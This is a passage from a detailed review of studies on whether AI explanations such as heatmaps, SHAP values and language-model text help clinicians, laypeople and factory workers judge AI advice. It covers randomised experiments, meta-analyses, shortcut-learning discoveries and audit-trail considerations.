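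The explanations made the clinicians slightly more confident without significantly changing their trust or their weight of advice, which went from 0.65 to 0.71. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which is how often clinicians relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or ignored it when it was further away. It rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, again not significantly. Ten people are too few to rule out a useful effect. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for part of any gain.

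### Right and wrong advice about skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues ran two experiments that include heatmaps and separate right advice from wrong advice (*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). In the first, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI's advice was right for ten photographs and wrong for two.

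The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. All four included the AI's prediction and its confidence. One had nothing else, one added a Grad-CAM heatmap, one added similar images with the same diagnosis, and one added a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Participants judged each photograph with and without the AI, so the researchers could calculate how much the advice changed their accuracy. The changes are in percentage points:

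| Shown with the prediction | Right advice | Wrong advice | All advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap made little difference. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised scores by 0.9 points when the advice was right and lowered them by 0.7 when it was wrong. So it didn't help laypeople recognise the AI's mistakes, but it didn't do much to persuade them either. The written explanation had a much stronger effect, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. After statistical adjustment, wrong advice with text lowered scores by 4.8 points more than wrong advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

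That wide interval is a reason not to assume the heatmap is harmless. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so each display had only about 310 judgements of wrong advice. If the heatmap comparison is about as uncertain as the text comparison, the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of several points.

DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the journal version for the text (13.4 and 21.1) and for wrong advice with the bare prediction (14.6). The heatmap figures come from the 2025 preprint.

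Text had the best overall result because the AI was right in ten of the 12 cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same, text would still beat the bare prediction until the AI was wrong about 42% of the time. Text would therefore suit a company that cared only about average accuracy, but not an auditor who wants people to catch the AI's mistakes, because people caught the fewest with it.

In the cases Xu and colleagues describe, the text mostly applied real medical criteria to moles that barely met them, and rarely invented signs of disease. For example, it described the two halves of a harmless mole as mismatched. A layperson could see some asymmetry but couldn't tell whether it was enough to matter.

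### The physicians' results

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name a skin disease from a photograph instead of choosing between two answers. They could enter up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7.

Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. The averages support this, but the 8.1-point difference between the bare prediction and text explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The experiment doesn't establish that explanations hurt physicians' accuracy, and it gives no good evidence that they helped.

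Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with the written explanation (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). Heatmaps raised their confidence by about three points, but Xu and colleagues report no similar improvement in how well it matched their accuracy.

The most encouraging finding was that wrong advice barely changed physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a firewall against the AI's mistakes. Experience may well protect physicians, but accuracy is a weak test of that here, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

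Xu and colleagues also counted participants as "deferential" if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. By this measure, 320 medical students who did the same task were more deferential than the physicians. But the measure can't distinguish someone who follows the AI from someone who doesn't know the answer. If physicians were right 11.5% of the time on the photographs the AI got wrong, and each saw two of them, 78% of physicians would count as deferential even if none of them looked at the advice. Students would get the label even more often if they knew less dermatology. To show whether students deferred more, the researchers would need to report how often people in each group switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

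In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the AI also explained its diagnoses. The score is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. The difference was statistically significant, although 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations and 22 did no better. This shows that specialists can benefit from explanations that use their own terms, but not whether they got better at accepting right advice or at rejecting wrong advice.

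### Heatmaps and text for chest X-rays

In another experiment, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (*Fool Me Once?*, 2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. They knew enough about the images that bad advice could make them less accurate. Each participant judged 80 images with AI advice that was right for 70% of them. Within each set of 20 images, the advice came with no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both a heatmap and a written explanation. The researchers told participants that the advice for each set came from a different AI model, although the same model made all the predictions.

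Averaged over all the images, accuracy was about the same with all four displays. But when the advice was wrong, people with only the written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both.

Participants nevertheless liked the written explanation best, so an organisation that chose its display by asking them would have picked the one that made them most likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The doctors ranked the heatmap last, slightly below no explanation, and thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

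Three radiologists had also rated how medically correct each explanation was, which could differ from whether the advice was right. For example, the AI might correctly diagnose pneumonia but highlight an irrelevant part of the lung, or wrongly diagnose it but highlight a real abnormality. In these mismatched cases, heatmaps made people 4.9 points less accurate than they were with no explanation. When the explanation was as correct as the advice, people did best with the heatmap and text together, 7.1 points better than with text alone and 4.5 points better than with the heatmap alone.

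The ratings didn't measure faithfulness, so they don't show that better attributions would protect anyone from following wrong advice. A faithful heatmap helps if it highlights something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as a hospital tag. But if the model misclassifies a real shadow on the lung, the heatmap highlights the shadow and makes the wrong diagnosis look well founded.

### Deliberately biased models

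Heatmaps should help most when a model relies on something irrelevant, because the highlighted area can expose the mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

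Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps might therefore have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it. The small average benefit fits the dog-breed experiment, in which heatmaps made people hesitate over a faulty model but did not lead them to reject it.

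These are probably the most relevant results for an audit trail, because the users were trained professionals, the models had a known fault and the control group saw the same advice. However, the clinicians judged only a few cases online and could not examine the patients, whereas a maintenance engineer who doubts a reading can often inspect the pump.

### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

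Explanations can also raise trust without containing any information about why the model made its predictions. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data passed, the model was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less than the 94.8% it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

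The researchers showed 83 online participants eight candidates each, with the model's prediction and one of three displays. The simplest gave the candidate's profile and the model's origin, including the university whose computer scientists had developed it. The second added the model's accuracy figures. The fullest also included the real exam results of similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. All of this information was correct, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

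Participants with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Their overreliance rate was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. Their trust score for the model was 25.3, compared with 16.8 among people with the simplest display. Twelve of the 28 people with the simplest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups, but nobody worked out the model's rule completely.

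Correll and colleagues' results show that people can become more trusting when a screen contains more information, even if that information has no bearing on whether the model is sound. The experiment doesn't show that SHAP values mislead people, because it deliberately left out scores for the importance of each input, which would have exposed the model's use of race and gender. A correct SHAP chart for one of the rejected candidates would have put race and gender at the top. A supplier that measures only trust can't tell whether its SHAP chart increased trust through its content or by making the screen look more thorough. One way to find out is to test the chart against a placebo, such as Dinu and colleagues' chart of random numbers.

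### Pooled estimates

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Pooling helps because most of the individual studies are small. The correlation supports the common belief that explanations make people more trusting, but it doesn't show whether people followed better advice as a result.

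*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no significant difference.

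An earlier, smaller meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, reached a similar result. People did better with explained AI advice than without AI, but no better than with unexplained advice. A supplier that compares explained advice only with no advice may therefore credit the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions.

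Neither performance estimate rules out an effect of explanations on individual decisions. In the chest X-ray experiment, overall accuracy was similar across displays even though text explanations made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Pooling overall accuracy across dozens of experiments can hide the same pattern. The estimates also combine attributions with written explanations, examples and other kinds of explanation, even though different kinds had quite different effects in the skin experiment.

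### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to build users' trust with post-hoc explanations. Their position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, was written by several dozen researchers from universities and companies. They trace the goal of user trust to a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2016, and argue that a decade later most explanations are still too shallow to help users make sense of a system.

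Afroogh and colleagues argue, among other things, that an explanation completely faithful to a complex model would itself be a model people could understand, so nobody would need the complex one. Any explanation people do need must therefore leave something out or get something wrong, and users can't tell which. Afroogh and colleagues would instead have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. In their view, people could then rely on the system because it performs consistently, without having to understand how it works.

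The argument is stronger against explanations that replace the model with a simpler one than against SHAP values. The pump model's attributions of 0.50 and 0.30 leave out a lot, but they aren't false, because they follow exactly from its four outputs. Explanations are also supposed to fill a gap left by testing against outcomes. If a model is right 90% of the time in tests, the duty engineer still doesn't know whether today's advice about pump 17 is wrong. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for finding faults during development, so they mainly object to showing users the results as a reason for trust.

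*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions than they or the AI would make alone only if it lets them verify the AI's advice. Most explanations don't, because they show what influenced the AI and leave people to solve the original problem themselves. For example, a layperson who sees a heatmap over a mole still has to decide whether the mole is a melanoma.

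Experiments with mazes support this view. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. Across five studies, 731 participants tried to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Some also saw an explanation, such as a highlighted path to the exit that the AI recommended.

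Highlighting the AI's suggested path through a maze reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, because people could check whether the path ran into a wall much faster than they could solve the maze themselves. It helped little in easier mazes, which people could solve about as quickly as they could check the path. Explanations that were harder to read lost this advantage, and people relied less on wrong advice when correct answers earned a larger reward.

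Attributions rarely make checking that easy, because they contain nothing like a path that visibly hits a wall. But they can direct an engineer to something that is quick to check. Looking up a pump's last service might take a minute if the record is on the same screen and half an hour if it is filed in another building. On this account, a plant could reduce overreliance more by putting the service record next to the SHAP chart than by improving the chart, though no one has tested this with maintenance staff.

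### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants, who chose ingredients to replace in meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing explained advice immediately, but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. Because the main comparison combined the three designs, it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

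In their skin diagnosis experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Half of the participants made a diagnosis before they saw the advice. The others saw the advice from the start, answered, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final answers were about equally accurate in both groups, among laypeople and physicians alike.

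The main evidence for having people decide before they see the advice is that fewer of them then counted as deferential. Among laypeople, the deferential share was on average 8.4 percentage points higher when the advice came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest difference was 19 points, for those with written explanations. Each of the eight combinations of display and order had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is about four people. The "deferential" label is also flawed because it includes people who didn't know the answer.

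The preprint's summary says that showing the advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. The final abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, is more cautious and fits the data better. It says only that showing the advice first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too reluctant to change their minds, so they may defend a wrong answer against good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take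 longer.

A first answer is also useful in an audit trail. If the log for pump 17 recorded that the duty engineer had put the risk of failure at 0.40 before seeing the model's 0.90, a reviewer could tell that the advice had changed the decision. Without the first answer, the reviewer could tell only that the engineer and the model agreed in the end. Measuring weight of advice also requires people to answer before they see the advice, so the trial with 63 clinicians had a possible safeguard built in. Doctors who see a system's recommendation as soon as they open a patient's file might therefore follow it more closely than the trial's scores suggest.

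## Reports from factories, hospitals and development teams

The best evidence that attributions help people at work comes from two Swiss factories. In one, engineers used SHAP values to find machines that were damaging chips. In the other, workers inspected circuit boards with or without heatmaps. Both studies measured results instead of asking users whether they liked the explanations.

### Finding bad machines in a chip factory

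*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes a study at Hitachi ABB, which makes high-power semiconductors. One of the company's transistor chips goes through 200 processes before a final electrical test. The researchers had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 production batches, and trained boosted trees to predict a batch's yield, the share of chips that pass the test. To keep the real figures secret, the company rescaled yield so that the worst batch scored 0 and the best 100.

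The researchers averaged the absolute SHAP values of each measurement and added up the averages for each process. For 159 of the 200 processes, the total was below 0.1. The two highest totals were 4.18 for an implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon, and 2.30 for an etching process. Engineers couldn't set these measurements directly, but they suspected the readings depended on which machine was used. So the researchers also averaged the SHAP values by machine. These averages ranged from −13.40 to +2.40 for the implantation machines and from −13.48 to +1.57 for the etching machines.

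Hitachi ABB then tested the worst and best machines on a new batch of 24 wafers, thin slices of silicon that each become 62 chips. Six wafers went through each combination, and all other processing was the same. These were the rescaled yields:

| | Worst implantation machine | Best implantation machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst etching machine | 38.2 | 50.6 |
| Best etching machine | 85.7 | 86.0 |

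SHAP identified the right machines but was a poor guide to how much each change would help. Someone who read the SHAP gaps between machines as forecasts would have expected about 16 units from better implantation and 15 from better etching. When each change was made from the worst pair of machines, better implantation gained 12.4 units and better etching gained 47.5. With the best etching machine already in use, better implantation added only 0.3. Senoner and colleagues explain that the gains aren't additive because a damaged chip can't be restored. The measured gains are also uncertain, since each combination had six wafers, all from one batch.

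The benefit to the factory was smaller than the 47.8 gain from changing both machines, because it didn't normally send every batch through the worst pair. Its past batches averaged 82.1, which was 3.9 units below the best pair. According to the company, using the best pair reduced yield loss by 21.7%.

Hitachi ABB later used the method on a different chip and changed two etching processes. Yield loss fell by 51.3% between February–June and July–August 2020. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may have contributed. The company also chose this chip because its yield was low, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one even without any changes.

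Simpler methods missed some of these problems. For the first chip, a lasso, a linear model that drops weak inputs, kept a single measurement from the implantation process and none from etching. A single decision tree did not flag the worst etching machine. But much of the improvement may come from the boosted trees themselves, since another way of ranking their inputs might have led to the same machines. The paper doesn't report whether a plain list of every machine's average yield would have been enough.

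The engineers used SHAP to learn about the factory, not to check whether a model's advice was justified. They could tolerate some errors in the attributions because they would be able to tell from the wafers whether the new machines were better. Production experts also suggested that the physical causes were particles shed by the bad implantation machines and scratches from the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine. The method can find only problems that vary between batches. If an oven had always been too hot, its temperature would have received no attribution.

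### Inspecting circuit boards with heatmaps

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps with experienced workers at a Siemens factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs. Twenty-eight of the boards had a visible defect, such as a missing component. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. The analysis covers 48 workers, 26 with heatmaps and 22 without.

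In a second randomised experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They saw a similar score, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of people's accuracy on images with and without a defect or lesion:

| Average | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
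| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers with heatmaps did better on every measure than those without, and took no longer, at about five seconds per board. Their balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). The heatmaps helped them both to accept right advice and to reject wrong advice, unlike in most of the experiments with clinicians.

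The result for wrong advice depends on only five boards, though. A table in the preprint by Senoner and colleagues shows that the AI raised three false alarms and missed two defects. That works out to workers without heatmaps accepting wrong advice 15 times out of 110, and those with heatmaps 4 times out of 130. One or two boards with especially clear heatmaps could account for much of that gap.

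The heatmaps mostly brought workers up to the AI's level of accuracy. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it, while those with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI.

The way the researchers made the heatmaps suggests that they just showed workers where to look, rather than helping them check the AI's reasoning. The AI compared each photograph with pictures of faultless boards, without having learned what defects look like, and the heatmap coloured the places that differed most. A worker could go straight to the coloured spot and compare it with the reference picture without thinking about the AI.

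When the researchers repeated the task with online workers with no inspection experience, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points. The factory workers had gained 7.7 and 11.0 points, so knowing the boards added little to the benefit. A group that saw only a circle around the suspicious spot would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

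The difference hardly matters to the inspectors, because a worker who sees that the coloured spot is dust has caught a false alarm, whatever the reason for looking there. Fok and Weld say a useful explanation should allow this kind of quick check. But the check works only when the mistake is visible at the highlighted place. It cannot catch a service flag that someone forgot to clear, because that flag looks the same as a valid one.

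The radiologists had no picture of the patient's healthy lungs for comparison, and the heatmaps made them more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so their gain in balanced accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms on images without lesions. The AI was wrong about five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists overruled fewer of these mistakes with heatmaps, though Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the drop. It is still a reason not to assume that the factory result applies to other kinds of images.

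Siemens funded one of the researchers, although according to the paper, funders had no control over the study. Defects were more common in the study than in ordinary work, which may have made the workers more alert.

### Shortcuts found with heatmaps

Researchers have also used attributions to discover faults that nobody planted. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers that had tested well on a standard set of photographs. It used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels. For some horse photographs, one model's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source.

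The researchers then edited the photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the second model's evidence for "horse" but barely affected the first model's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second model changed its answer from car to horse. They used the heatmap to decide what to test, and the results proved that the second model used the tag.

In the same study, the researchers looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing that the first model recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added to make the images square. They found this shortcut only after a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity, and they confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the model's output.

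*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a different type of model that also highlighted the tags, as well as the bars and fences in many horse photographs. Researchers already knew about the tags by then, so the result is further evidence that models learn them but not an independent discovery.

In the COVID-19 case, the first sign of trouble was how the data had been collected, not a heatmap. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected a problem because developers had taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. A model could then use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. The researchers trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, where the models lost half of their predictive performance.

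Saliency maps then suggested what the models might be using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, and the edges of the image. The researchers followed this up with two further tests:

- They trained other networks to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients so that they resembled those of infected patients, and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs, but often added or removed letters and arrows too.
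- They swapped the side markers between images of infected and uninfected patients. This changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The comparison with random patches makes it unlikely that the editing itself caused the change.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that tests at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. Their models used the patient's position in the image, which was predictive in both datasets. A shortcut that works at every test site won't lower the model's accuracy there, but attributions can give researchers reason to suspect it.

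Saliency maps without a follow-up test don't establish whether a model uses the features they highlight. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. They also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. Removing the wires from the images, and comparing the effect with that of removing random patches, would help show whether the model uses them.

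Factory inspection systems can learn shortcuts too. Many, like the one at Siemens, are trained only on faultless products and then look for anomalies. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared the highlighted pixels with outlines of the real anomalies and found that every model it tested relied on the wrong features in at least some cases. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such shortcuts are widespread in models trained without labels. As with tumours, comparing maps with outlines gives weaker evidence than pasting a tag into the image.

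### Why the discoveries don't give a success rate

These cases show that attributions can help to expose a shortcut, but not how often they do. Twenty published discoveries would be a high success rate if people had inspected 25 faulty models, and a low one if they had inspected 2,000. Nobody knows the total, because a team that sees nothing wrong in its heatmaps has little reason to publish and may never learn that it missed something. The aeroplane padding is known only because the researchers also tried another method.

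Published reports also leave out false alarms. A team might spend a week investigating a highlighted corner of an image that turns out not to matter, and nobody outside the company would hear about it. The published models were also unusually likely to have faults to find. The COVID-19 data, for example, came from such different sources that a model trained on it was likely to learn a shortcut. Experiments with planted faults do give success rates, but only for faults that researchers chose.

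### Who uses attributions

In each of these cases, the people using the attributions could test their suspicions by rerouting wafers, editing photographs or retraining a model. Researchers could also test theirs when SHAP monitoring helped them trace a broken data connection in hospital records. A borrower who is given a list of reasons for a refused loan cannot run such tests.

Interviews suggest that developers are also the main users. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with people in industry, found that organisations used explanations mostly to help developers debug models, and less often to inform the people those models affected. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites similar findings from earlier research. It also describes 22 interviews that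 a researcher named Cools conducted at the BBC. The broadcaster's policies called for transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted and applied them differently.

Use of explanation tools has probably grown since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interviews and other studies, concludes that since 2023 practitioners have made these tools part of their daily work. They increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME to show the inputs and outputs that matter most to a particular audience.

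That may make a chart easier to read, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose a team removes the service flag from the pump model's chart because engineers care more about sensor readings. The chart then shows the 0.30 for vibration but not the 0.50 for the service flag, which should prompt someone to check the service history. The full set of values therefore needs to stay in the log, even if the chart omits some of them.

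Surveys are weak evidence of how widely attributions are used, because people who already use them are more likely to take part. *Position* (2026) reports that 34 of 43 researchers and practitioners used post-hoc methods, but only about a fifth of the 43 worked in industry. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents its interviews as the first qualitative study of how practitioners use explanations for language systems, so evidence from that field is recent.

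None of these interviews and surveys compared teams that used attributions with similar teams that didn't, so they can show what people use attributions for, but not whether attributions helped them find more faults. Someone who remembers a bug that SHAP helped to find may not know how many others it missed, or whether an ordinary data check would have found that bug sooner.

### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

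Clinicians in one interview study cared more about the accuracy of an alert than the accuracy of its explanation. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in intensive care in Australia about a system that predicts a patient's decline up to eight hours ahead.

The researchers showed 14 clinicians two real cases, each with explanations from two methods. In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, and the other method didn't list it. In the second, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts didn't worry the clinicians much. Twelve said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and weigh it against everything else they knew. Six cared more about accurate predictions than accurate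 explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation.

However, every alert in the study was correct, so the interviews offered no comparison with false alerts. The study therefore doesn't show that conflicting explanations are harmless. A clinician who ignores a bad explanation and goes to see the patient loses nothing when the alert is correct, but a strange explanation might be the only sign on the screen that an alert is false. Unlike the data scientists who had to choose between conflicting explanations, these clinicians could also examine the patient.

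Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first decide whether to trust a system, and less as they gain experience with it. This is plausible, since someone who has seen a hundred correct alerts has better evidence than a chart provides, but the study did not observe how trust changed. The researchers interviewed each of the 14 participants once. Eleven had used decision-support tools, none of them based on AI, and the other three had no experience with computerised ones. Their answers are mostly predictions about how they would come to trust an AI system.

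If the prediction is right, experienced staff will stop reading the explanations just as they come to rely on the alerts, and may not notice when a model starts to depend on an outdated input. Instead of expecting daily users to do the auditing, a plant could ask a separate reviewer to examine a sample of stored records each month, including cases where the model later proved wrong.

One junior doctor raised a different concern, that such tools could become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust written data more than someone's intuition. The same could happen in a control room if a technician says that pump 17 sounds fine but the screen shows a risk of 0.90 with two explanatory bars beneath it.
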